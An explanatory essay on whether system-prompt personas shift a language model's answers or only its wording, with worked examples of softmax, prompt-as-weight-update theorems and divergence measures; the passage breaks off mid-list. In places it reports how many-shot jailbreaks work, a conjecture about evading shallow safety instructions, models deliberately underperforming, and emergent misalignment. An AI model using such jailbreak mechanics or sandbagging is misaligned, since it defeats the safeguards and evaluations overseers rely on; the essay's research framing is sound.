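# Whether system-prompt framing changes a language model's output distribution as well as its surface wording

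## What a system prompt is and what the question asks

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before a conversation, describing how it should behave. The application's developer usually writes it, and users rarely see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes it as guidelines that apply throughout the conversation and take precedence over what the user types. In the paper's example, the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, so the model should refuse when a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach.

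Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the ones for its consumer apps in *System Prompts*. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, is several thousand words long. Some of its instructions concern manner, such as using a warm tone, few bullet points, and no emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one. Others concern substance. For example, if a user asks whether to make a trade, Claude should avoid a confident recommendation and supply the facts the user needs to decide.

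The effect is less obvious when a prompt only gives the model a role or describes the user, without instructing it on the content of its answers. Such a prompt might change only the wording, or it might also change which answers the model gives and how it computes them.

### How a chat model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average Claude token at about 3.5 English characters. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution.

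*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with a vocabulary of four entries. After the words "refund order please", the model scores "look up the order" at 2.5, "escalate the case" at 1.35, "ask for clarification" at 1.0 and "deny the request" at −1.0. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent.

A separate program, the decoder, then picks one token. In sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures this as throwing a dart at a stick of unit length, cut into one piece per token. In greedy decoding, the program throws no dart and takes the largest piece. A setting called temperature, T, rescales the pieces beforehand. With zᵢ for the score of token i, the formula is:

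pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the refund example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option's probability from 64 to 87 percent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45 percent. Temperature never changes the ranking of the options, but a system prompt can because it changes the scores themselves.

The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The output distribution assigns each complete answer a probability, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal count roughly 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody can write the whole distribution out. Researchers instead estimate it from repeated samples, or they ask questions with a few permitted answers and read off the probabilities of those.

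The choice of decoder affects what an experiment can detect. Suppose a system prompt cuts the leading option in the refund example from 64 to 45 percent. Greedy decoding would still print the same option, so the output would not show the change. Experimenters do not always control this choice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers using the company's current models to leave temperature out of their requests, and the *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

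### One sequence of tokens

Before a chat reaches the model, software called a chat template joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one string. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and who wrote it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says that every such model, chat-trained or not, only continues a sequence of tokens. The markers differ between models, even when different teams trained them from the same base. According to the guide, using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

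The label "system" means different things in different places. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the harmony format for its open gpt-oss models defines five roles, which take priority in this order when they conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt. The system message itself contains technical settings and a fixed identity line, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", which should always stay, according to the guide.

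A system prompt is a run of tokens at the start of the same sequence as the rest of the model's input. It follows a marker that training has given special authority.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, the feed-forward part works on each position separately, and both add their results to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and likens it to a communication channel, since the stream does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. *A Geometric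 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the attention update and the feed-forward update. Activations are the numbers that the model computes along the way, including the states of this stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

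Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the last position is therefore the only one with access to the entire input. The next token depends on the scores at that position. A system prompt comes before the user's question, so it can affect the activations at every position in the question, but its own activations cannot depend on the question. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between layers and positions. If "You are a pirate" changes the first word of a reply, its influence has passed through the residual stream, and researchers can look for it there.

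### Persona framing and address framing

Persona framing tells the model who or what it is, and can be as short as "You are a grumpy old man." Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested personas including a Shakespearean actor, a Python programmer and a kindergarten teacher.

Address framing concerns how the prompt addresses the model and identifies the user, as in "The user is a nurse on a children's ward". It also includes the prompt's tone, the role label on a message, and grammatical person. Anthropic's published prompt describes its model in the third person ("Claude uses a warm tone"), whereas OpenAI's identity line addresses the model as "you". Neumann and colleagues cite earlier findings that information about either the model's role or the user can bias the answers.

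Real prompts mix the two and add direct instructions. Hugging Face's guide includes a prompt for "a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate", which explicitly specifies a style but keeps the role of a chatbot. "You are a pirate" includes no explicit instruction about style, so the model could adopt just a pirate's accent, or perhaps also a pirate's opinions and gaps in medical knowledge. According to one hypothesis, the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters during training, and the prompt helps select one of them.

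Any comparison also needs a neutral condition, which is hard to find. Even "You are a helpful assistant" is a bland persona. A gpt-oss model run as OpenAI recommends has a persona line in its prompt even when the operator adds nothing.

### Three questions about one mushroom

Suppose someone sends a photograph and asks, "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" The table shows how one model might answer under three system prompts. The answers and percentages are invented.

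| System prompt | A typical opening | Answers that advise against eating it | Answers that call it probably fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | "I wouldn't eat that one." | 97% | 3% |
| "You are a pirate." | "Arr, keep that out o' yer gob." | 97% | 3% |
| "You are a forager who eats first and checks later." | "I've eaten plenty like that one." | 60% | 40% |

In the table, the output distribution changes under both personas. To establish such a change in practice, a researcher has to show that answers vary more between prompts than they do under a single prompt, because sampling the same prompt twice also gives different answers. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation unrelated to the prompt's text, such as which other requests a server processes in the same batch.

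*Does the shift alter the content or only the wording?* The pirate prompt changes nearly every sentence but leaves the advice the same, so it shifts only the wording. The forager prompt shifts the content, since four answers in ten now encourage someone to eat an unidentified mushroom. The amount of visible change is a poor guide to whether the content has changed. A pirate answer is recognizable from its first word, while a forager answer could match the neutral one except that "wouldn't" has become "would". A single sample can also mislead, because six forager answers in ten contain a warning, and a tester who saw one of those could conclude that the prompt had changed only the voice.

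Content and wording are harder to separate in real answers than in the table. If the pirate omits the suggestion to consult an expert, or the forager replaces "I can't be sure" with "should be all right", someone has to decide whether the answer itself has changed. Divergence measures, which quantify the difference between two distributions, are not enough to settle that on their own.

The pirate prompt in Hugging Face's guide shows how hard it is to separate a persona's effect on wording from its effect on content. Asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model replies in thick dialect that helicopters are not food and the number is none. The persona seems to change only the wording of that part, but it may also have changed the content of the model's examples of proper food, which begin with a "plate o' grog", although grog is a drink. The guide doesn't include the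 same model's answer without the pirate line, so readers can't tell how much of the reply is due to the persona.

Usama and Chang ask what a system prompt changes inside the model. It might only adjust the probabilities of a few tokens at the output layer, or it might restructure the representations that the model builds throughout its computation. Neither possibility determines whether the content of the answer changes. A pirate voice might require extensive changes in the middle layers and leave the advice intact, and the forager's bad advice might depend on a small adjustment near the end. The forager's answer also doesn't show whether the persona changed the model's assessment of the mushroom. The activations might still represent the mushroom as dangerous while the model writes that it is fine, or the persona might have altered that assessment too.

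### Who needs the answer

Operators often write system prompts to give a product some character. A cooking site that makes its chatbot an easygoing forager wants the charm without the 40 percent. Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of what their system prompts do, and that operators appear to write and revise them ad hoc. They also recount how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, adopted racist personas and produced hate speech in July 2025. xAI blamed unauthorized changes to the system prompt. Within one week the company deleted a line that encouraged well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, added another to much the same effect, and then removed a line about dry humor and vulgarity. xAI evidently made all these edits to address the same problem, although the humor line could be classed as wording and the others as content.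 The explanation is xAI's own, and the incident was not a controlled comparison.

Some social scientists use personas as survey respondents. They tell a model that it is, say, a retired farmer or a young nurse, give it a questionnaire, and treat its answers as an estimate of what such people think. This method can work only if personas change the opinions the model expresses as well as its wording. Even then, researchers must show that the changes resemble the real differences between farmers and nurses.

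Auditors often test a model under a single system prompt or none. The more a prompt changes the content of the model's answers, the less their results apply under other prompts. For example, the system prompt that Anthropic publishes applies to its apps but not to its API, so an audit through the API with no added prompt tests a configuration that app users never encounter. Those users can't easily notice the difference. As Neumann and colleagues observe, people may attribute behavior to the model when it results from a prompt, and an operator can change that prompt at any time without telling them.

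Auditors also have reason to care what a system prompt changes inside the model. Usama and Chang reason that a sufficiently clever input could get around a safety instruction that modifies only shallow layers or the final scores, whereas an instruction that reshapes deeper representations may hold up better under attack. Measuring depth alone cannot confirm this conjecture, because an attacker's text passes through the same layers and can reshape the same representations.

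## What the workings of language models already settle

A system prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training has set in every layer's matrices. The same weights process "You are a pirate" and "You are a helpful assistant", so any effect of the prompt has to come through the activations. The structure of a transformer also limits how the prompt can affect the output, which rules out one reading of "the prompt changes only the surface" without an experiment.

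### The path from prompt to answer

In the question "Is this mushroom safe to eat?", the vector that enters the first layer at "eat" depends only on the token, whatever the system prompt. The feed-forward layers handle each position separately, so only attention can carry information from the system prompt to "eat". Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at "eat" with the keys at "eat" and all earlier positions, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Attention then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The system prompt affects later positions only through its keys and values, so a server can compute these once, store them and discard the prompt's text without affecting the answers.

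A system prompt often affects the output indirectly, through other tokens. The position of "mushroom" in the question may draw on "pirate" in the prompt, and a layer later the position of "eat" may draw on "mushroom". The reply adds another step, because an opening "Arr" makes more dialect likely, but "Arr" itself became likely only because of attention to the prompt. A small exception is that some models encode each token's absolute position, so a prompt of any content changes the activations by moving the question later in the sequence. Comparing prompts of equal length removes that effect.

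A language model computes next-token probabilities by applying a fixed matrix and softmax to the activation vector at the last position. If two prompts produce different probabilities, those vectors must differ. The last token is usually the same marker under both prompts, so the difference must come from what the layers added.

A prompt can change a model's activations but have little or no effect on its output probabilities, since later layers may cancel the change. An ordinary attention layer gives every earlier token some weight, so practically any prompt changes the activations, even a line of gibberish. Researchers therefore learn nothing new from finding only that activations differ between two prompts.

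### Three meanings of "only surface"

Changing the framing of a system prompt always changes something inside the model, so calling the effect "only surface" must be a claim about the kind of change. People make at least three such claims, and one can be true of a prompt when another is false.

One is that the change is confined to a few layers, perhaps the last ones, where the scores take shape. This is close to the question Usama and Chang asked, but it does not separate wording from content. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models matched pairs of conversations that ended with a request for five movies. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages contained hints of race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference. The hints often changed which movies the models recommended. Recommendations tended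 to change more when the activation difference at a selected set of layers was larger, with correlations of up to 0.87 across the conversations in a condition, and removing that difference during generation could suppress the change. The hints came from the user rather than a system prompt, and the researchers had picked the layers because they carried the effect. Movie titles are content, however, so the result shows that a localized signal can change more than wording.

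Another meaning concerns features, the properties that activations encode, often as directions in the space of possible vectors. A pirate prompt might cause large changes in every layer, all along directions for dialect and tone, without affecting whatever determines whether the model answers "safe" or "not safe". This meaning comes closest to the distinction between a shift in wording and a shift in content, but it is hard to check because one direction can affect both. For example, a feature for confidence would affect both the tone of a sentence and whether it includes a warning.

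In the last sense, a superficial prompt leaves the model's representation of what is true intact, even if the forager calls a dangerous mushroom fine. Such a prompt could still do harm, because the intact representation would be of little help to someone about to eat the mushroom. It would matter a great deal to someone studying deception.

### A prompt as a change of weights

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but its effect can be expressed as a change to them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer block with a prompt gives the same output as the same block with no prompt and different feed-forward weights.

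The feed-forward part starts by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Suppose that at some token the attention output is *a* without the prompt and *a* + δ with it. With the prompt, the multiplication gives W(*a* + δ). To get the same result from *a* alone, add this matrix to W:

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

When ΔW multiplies *a*, aᵀa cancels ‖a‖² and leaves Wδ, the missing part. The update has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector, and it is the smallest change to W, by sum of squared entries, that gives Wδ when multiplied by *a*.

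For example, let W be a single row of weights, (1, 3), and let the attention output be (2, 1) without the prompt and (2, 2) with it. The products are 5 and 8. The formula gives an update of (1.2, 0.6), so the new weights are (2.2, 3.6), and multiplying them by the original (2, 1) gives 8, the same as the product with the prompt. Now suppose the next token has an attention output of (1, 1) without the prompt and (1, 1.5) with it. The original weights with the prompt give 5.5, but the updated weights without it give 5.8. Each token therefore needs its own update.

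The proof requires that *a* is not zero. In real transformers, the residual stream carries the attention output past the feed-forward part, so the proof also needs a second correction that adds δ to the block's output. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the single-block version to all positions, later blocks and layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers.

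Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that changing a model's weights can also reproduce the effect of a prompt in the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, four families of open models. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars "from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot". They then removed the prompt, recomputed the weights for every token, and compared the output with that of the prompted model. At 32-bit precision, the two models chose the same token every time. At 16-bit precision, they agreed on 87.5 percent of tokens, and on all of them after the researchers switched to a more stable form of the update.

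The robot prompt is effectively persona framing, but the theorem does not show that personas rewire the model. The model never computes the update, ΔW, which belongs to a different calculation that would have had the same output. The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so a pirate accent and a forager's bad advice each have a ΔW. It also does not show where in the network the prompt has its effect. Goldwaser and colleagues note that one could in theory put the prompt's whole influence into the final layer, and they spread it over all layers partly for practical reasons.

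The need for a new update at every token is more informative. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried replacing these updates with a single one fitted to a set of examples. For instructions to add or multiply numbers, the fixed update matched the prompt perfectly. For an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely, toxicity fell to 6.2 percent with the fixed update and 6.7 percent with the prompt. For naming a country's capital, however, accuracy was 79 percent with the prompt and only 47.6 percent with the fixed update. Some instructions apparently have much the same effect on every input and others don't, although part of the gap on capitals may come from the fitting method, which the paper describes as prone to overfitting.

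The same test could help show whether a persona changes more than wording. A single update might reproduce most of a persona that changes only the wording, while one that changes answers question by question should be harder to compress. Success would not prove that a persona affects only wording, because a single update also captured correct sums in the arithmetic results, and a correct sum is content. The published tasks involved instructions and new facts, so it is not yet known how well a single update would reproduce a persona such as a pirate.

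### A prompt as evidence about who is speaking

Two other accounts start from what a model learns in training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, web pages and forum threads. A good guess about who is writing helps the model predict what that person will write next. Post-training then adjusts the model to reply as a helpful assistant.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people can use everyday psychological words without attributing to the models human characteristics they lack. In the simple version, the chatbot plays a single character. In a subtler version, it is "a superposition of simulacra within a multiverse of possible characters", meaning that many characters could have produced the conversation so far, and the model's predictions draw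 on all of them. A system prompt makes some of those characters a better fit than others.

A model should therefore perform worse when the character it is simulating would. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* also treats prompts as initial conditions for simulating an agent, and it reports that models can perform below their actual ability. So a low score under one persona may underestimate what the model can do under another.

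*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas, and that post-training updates this distribution, with each training example serving as evidence about what the assistant is like. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift it further. In this account, many-shot jailbreaks work because their long prompts are full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, which are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

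The account implies that wording can affect content. *The persona selection model* cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to use archaic bird names and found that it could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. On this account, learning the old names changed the content of the model's answers because a writer who uses such names probably lived at that time. Betley's group changed the model's training, not its prompt, but a prompt written in archaic English ought to count as evidence in the same way.

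A small calculation shows what this could do to accuracy. Suppose the model's distribution contains two characters. A careful one has a prior probability of 0.9 and answers 90 percent of questions correctly. A careless one has a prior of 0.1 and gets 50 percent right. Before any prompt, expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Now the operator adds a prompt that is five times likelier to appear before the careless character's words than before the careful one's. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the careless character:

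P(careless | prompt) = (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 0.36

Expected accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76. The prompt can cause this drop without mentioning accuracy, as long as it resembles the text that usually surrounds careless people. A prompt equally likely under both characters would leave accuracy at 0.86, even if it changed the voice a lot.

A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the careless character's probability to 0.74, and a third would raise it to 0.93. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds a theory on this accumulation of evidence. The theory predicts that a model given more examples of a persona will at some point suddenly behave much more like it, and that adding a vector to the model's activations will shift the point where this jump occurs. The paper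 tests the theory on five kinds of persona.

The factor of five is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody has measured how much likelier a given prompt is under one character than another, and a theorist who chooses the factor afterward can fit almost any result. One reader made a similar complaint in the comments on *the persona selection model*. The post's leading evidence is that models trained to write insecure code went on to express wishes to harm people, supposedly because malicious characters write such code. The reader argued that if the models had stayed harmless, one could have said just as easily that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. A co-author replied that the code looked malicious and not merely sloppy. The reader disagreed but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The reader seems right to ask for predictions made in advance, and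 prompts are an easy way to test some.

### One assistant in many voices

The rival view is that post-training fixes a single assistant character and prompts mostly change its style. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI quoted in a comment on *the persona selection model*, describes how this might happen. A pre-trained model has flexible machinery for simulating authors, and a prompt can supply the author's properties. Post-training then hard-codes some of those properties, such as being a helpful and honest chatbot. After that, "You are a careless forager" could change how the assistant talks without changing its character. The commenter considered the difference between the two views very small, at least up to this stage of training.

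Ordinary experience gives the expectation some support. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes consumer chatbots as keeping to a role far more robustly than models without fine-tuning, which drift between voices and personalities.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to announce the result of a coin flip. If it is heads, the assistant will solve a problem about dice, and if it is tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants of the setup, the pre-trained version of the model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The assistant's preferences evidently affected what the model wrote for the user, which is odd if the assistant is just one character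 among many. But when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it continued with the metadata of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, much as a pre-trained model would. The researchers don't think such observations settle the matter.

The two accounts can be almost impossible to tell apart with a short prompt. Suppose post-training has cut the prior probability of the careless character from 0.1 to 0.001. The same prompt now raises it only to 0.005, and expected accuracy drops by less than a fifth of a percentage point. An experimenter would see the assistant's voice change while its answers stayed almost the same, as they would if its character were fixed. More evidence makes the accounts easier to distinguish. Five independent cues of that strength would raise the probability of the careless character from 0.001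 to 0.76, whereas no number of cues should change a hard-coded character.

### Where the predictions differ

| Experiment | If the prompt selects a character | If the prompt restyles a fixed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Name a persona that suggests carelessness, without asking for errors | Accuracy falls toward that of the persona | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Add more cues to the same persona | Answers hardly change, then change steeply, then level off | The style gets stronger and the answers stay put |
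| Use dialect or old-fashioned language and name no persona | Answers shift toward those of people who write that way | Only the wording shifts |
| Ask about topics the prompt does not mention | Answers shift together, as they would between two people | Answers shift only where the prompt gives an instruction |

The first experiment needs careful design because a fixed assistant can also play a role. If a prompt tells it to be a forager who eats first and checks later, an obedient assistant might give reckless advice as a performance, and its answers would look just like those of a newly selected character. Prompts that hint at a persona without describing its behavior are therefore more useful than explicit ones. Writing in pirate dialect might also reduce accuracy simply because it is an unusual way to solve an arithmetic problem, so a good design includes an equally stylized persona with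 no reputation for being wrong.

Tests of what the model represents as true cannot by themselves distinguish role-play from restyling. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe the error. In the first kind of role-play, the model still represents the truth internally, as it does when only its style changes. The tests therefore have to be considered together with the model's answer. A wrong answer alongside an intact representation suggests that the model is playing a character who errs, while a right answer in a strange voice suggests that the assistant has changed only its style.

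Refusals are a poor test for a different reason. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training may add something like a content filter, which would apply to every character the model simulates. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of an anthrax recipe outside any chat, it changed the subject every time. A model could therefore refuse the same requests under every persona and still answer questions about mushrooms differently depending on the persona.

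## How a change in the output distribution is measured

To test these predictions, a researcher first measures how much the output distribution differs between two prompts, and then works out how much of that difference lies in the answer and how much in its wording.

### Three measures of difference

Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the model's reply can begin only with "No", "Perhaps" or "Yes". In this invented example, the probabilities of these words are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 under a neutral system prompt, and 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 under a persona.

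The most common measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the persona's distribution and Q for the neutral one, it is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

"No" contributes 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.70) = −0.1682, "Perhaps" contributes nothing, and "Yes" contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 0.3296. The total is 0.161 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Swapping P and Q gives 0.126 nats, so a KL figure is ambiguous without its direction.

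KL also has no upper limit. If a persona gives "Arr" a probability of 0.05 and the neutral prompt gives it one in a million, that word alone adds 0.54 nats. It would add 1.23 nats if the neutral probability were one in a trillion, though no reader of the neutral answers could tell the difference. Yan and colleagues faced this problem with movie recommendations, because the first piece of a culturally specific title can be likely in one condition and almost impossible in the other. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead, which compares each distribution with their average, M:

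JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the mushroom example, M is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the two KL terms are 0.030 and 0.039, and JSD is 0.035 nats. JSD is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats or exactly one bit. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives another reason to prefer JSD to KL. Researchers often have only the most likely tokens from each distribution, and KL may be undefined when a token appears in only one list.

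Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. It is the easiest of the three to interpret, because no yes-or-no property of the output can differ in probability between the two prompts by more than this amount. It also limits how well anyone can guess the prompt from a single output. If both prompts are equally likely, the best possible guesser is right ½ × (1 + 0.20) = 60 percent of the time.

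### Scoring the same text under two prompts

Researchers can use teacher forcing to measure how a system prompt changes a model's next-token probabilities. They fix one reply, run the model on it after each prompt, and record the probabilities at every position. If the model wrote a new reply under each prompt, the replies would soon diverge, and the differences in their text would also affect the probabilities. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) generated each reply once under a neutral prompt. The model was then run on that reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. A hash of the token IDs confirmed that the reply was identical in both runs.

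The results for single tokens add up to a result for the whole reply. A reply's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two prompts is a sum over positions *t*:

ln [P(reply) / Q(reply)] = Σₜ ln [P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) / Q(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)]

The average of this sum over many replies sampled under the persona estimates KL(P‖Q) for complete answers. If the replies are sampled under the neutral prompt instead, the average estimates −KL(Q‖P). If they come from a human or another model, it estimates neither divergence.

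A fixed reply can also make a persona's influence look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose the reply begins with "Arr", which has a probability of 0.6 under the pirate prompt and 0.0001 under the neutral one. That word adds 8.7 nats to the difference in log-probability. After it, dialect is likely under both prompts because the reply already contains some, so later words might add only a few tenths of a nat each. These small differences understate the persona's influence on the rest of the reply, because a model with the neutral prompt would almost never have written "Arr" and would have continued quite differently.

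A difference in next-token probabilities also does not necessarily affect any answer. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed identical text in messages labeled as the model's own, the user's or the system's. In many of the models tested, the label changed the next-token predictions along that text. But when six of the models were asked an unrelated multiplication question, at least 93 percent of the answers were correct whatever the label.

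### When the provider hides the probabilities

Teacher forcing is straightforward with an open model, but with a closed one the researcher depends on what the provider returns, which is often only text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23 percent of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities, and these covered only the top 5 to 20 tokens. According to a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, neither of those models returns log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of the company's reasoning models had offered them. The returned values are also unstable. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter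 "x" over two weeks, the log-probability of each token fluctuated around an average.

The remaining option is to sample many answers under each prompt and compare the two collections. This is easy if the question has a few permitted answers, because the researcher can count how often each one appears. Free text is harder because almost every answer is unique, so even two collections sampled under the same prompt would share almost no complete answers. The researcher has to reduce each answer to something comparable, and how they do this determines which differences the study can find.

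One way to compare outputs with little computation is to count words. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical language models, pools the tokens of all a model's responses into one frequency distribution and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two of these distributions. The paper rightly describes the result as a measure of lexical surface shift only. "It is safe, not poisonous" and "It is poisonous, not safe" have opposite meanings, but their JSD is zero because they contain the same words.

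Another approach scores pairs of answers for similarity, using a function called a kernel. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether two collections of completions come from the same distribution by checking whether pairs from different collections are less alike than pairs from the same one. Some kernels can detect any difference given enough samples, but may need a great many. The paper therefore focuses on string kernels, including one that counts how many substitutions it takes to turn one completion into another. String kernels need fewer samples, but counting substitutions gives a pirate persona's spelling of "your" the same weight as a changed dose.

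### Separating the answer from its wording

KL has a property that turns the distinction between content and wording into arithmetic. Suppose each answer consists of a content *c*, such as yes or no, and a wording *w*, such as plain English or dialect. Any joint probability factors into P(c, w) = P(c) P(w|c), so the logarithm inside KL splits in two:

ln [P(c, w) / Q(c, w)] = ln [P(c) / Q(c)] + ln [P(w|c) / Q(w|c)]

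Averaging both sides over answers drawn from P gives:

KL(P(c, w)‖Q(c, w)) = KL(P(c)‖Q(c)) + Σ꜀ P(c) KL(P(w|c)‖Q(w|c))

The first term on the right is the content shift. The sum after it is the wording shift, which measures how differently the model phrases the same answer under the two prompts, averaged over the answers it gives with the persona.

Suppose a user asks whether to see a doctor about a cough. Under the neutral prompt, the model answers yes with probability 0.8 and uses plain wording with probability 0.95, whichever answer it gives. A pirate persona lowers the probability of plain wording to 0.05 but doesn't change the probability of yes. The content term is then zero, and the wording term is 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.95) + 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.65 nats. A persona of a farmer who distrusts doctors lowers the probability of yes to 0.6 but doesn't change the wording probabilities. The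 wording term is then zero, and the content term is 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.105 nats.

| Persona | Probability of yes | Probability of plain wording | Content shift (nats) | Wording shift (nats) | Total KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0.90 |
| Farmer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.20 |
| Pirate who distrusts doctors | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.90 |

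The pirate prompt's divergence is 25 times the farmer prompt's, but of the two, only the farmer prompt makes the model more likely to give advice that leaves a cough untreated. The size of the total divergence therefore doesn't show whether the change matters. The last row shows a more serious problem with reporting a single number, because adding the bad advice to the pirate voice raises total KL by only 4 percent and leaves total variation unchanged. A study has to measure content separately to find the content shift.

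The researcher still has to decide what counts as content before using the formula. Suppose another persona leaves the probability of yes at 0.8 but cuts the probability of a warning about dangerous symptoms from 0.9 to 0.3, equally for both answers. If the researcher records only yes or no, the whole 1.03-nat shift counts as wording. If the categories also record whether there was a warning, the whole shift counts as content.

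Published measures also depend on how replies are sorted into categories. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed systems, measures drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes (such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human). The paper notes that this statistic cannot detect a changed answer if the system answered both times. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models whether they would take extra resources or capabilities, sorted the replies into seeking, declining and hedging, and counted only declining as aligned. If a persona made a model hedge where it would otherwise have declined, the model would look less aligned under this scheme, but a scheme that grouped hedging with declining would show no change. Kaplan says that the categories are a matter of judgment.

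### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test for free-text answers that needs no access to probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Sample *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the changed one.
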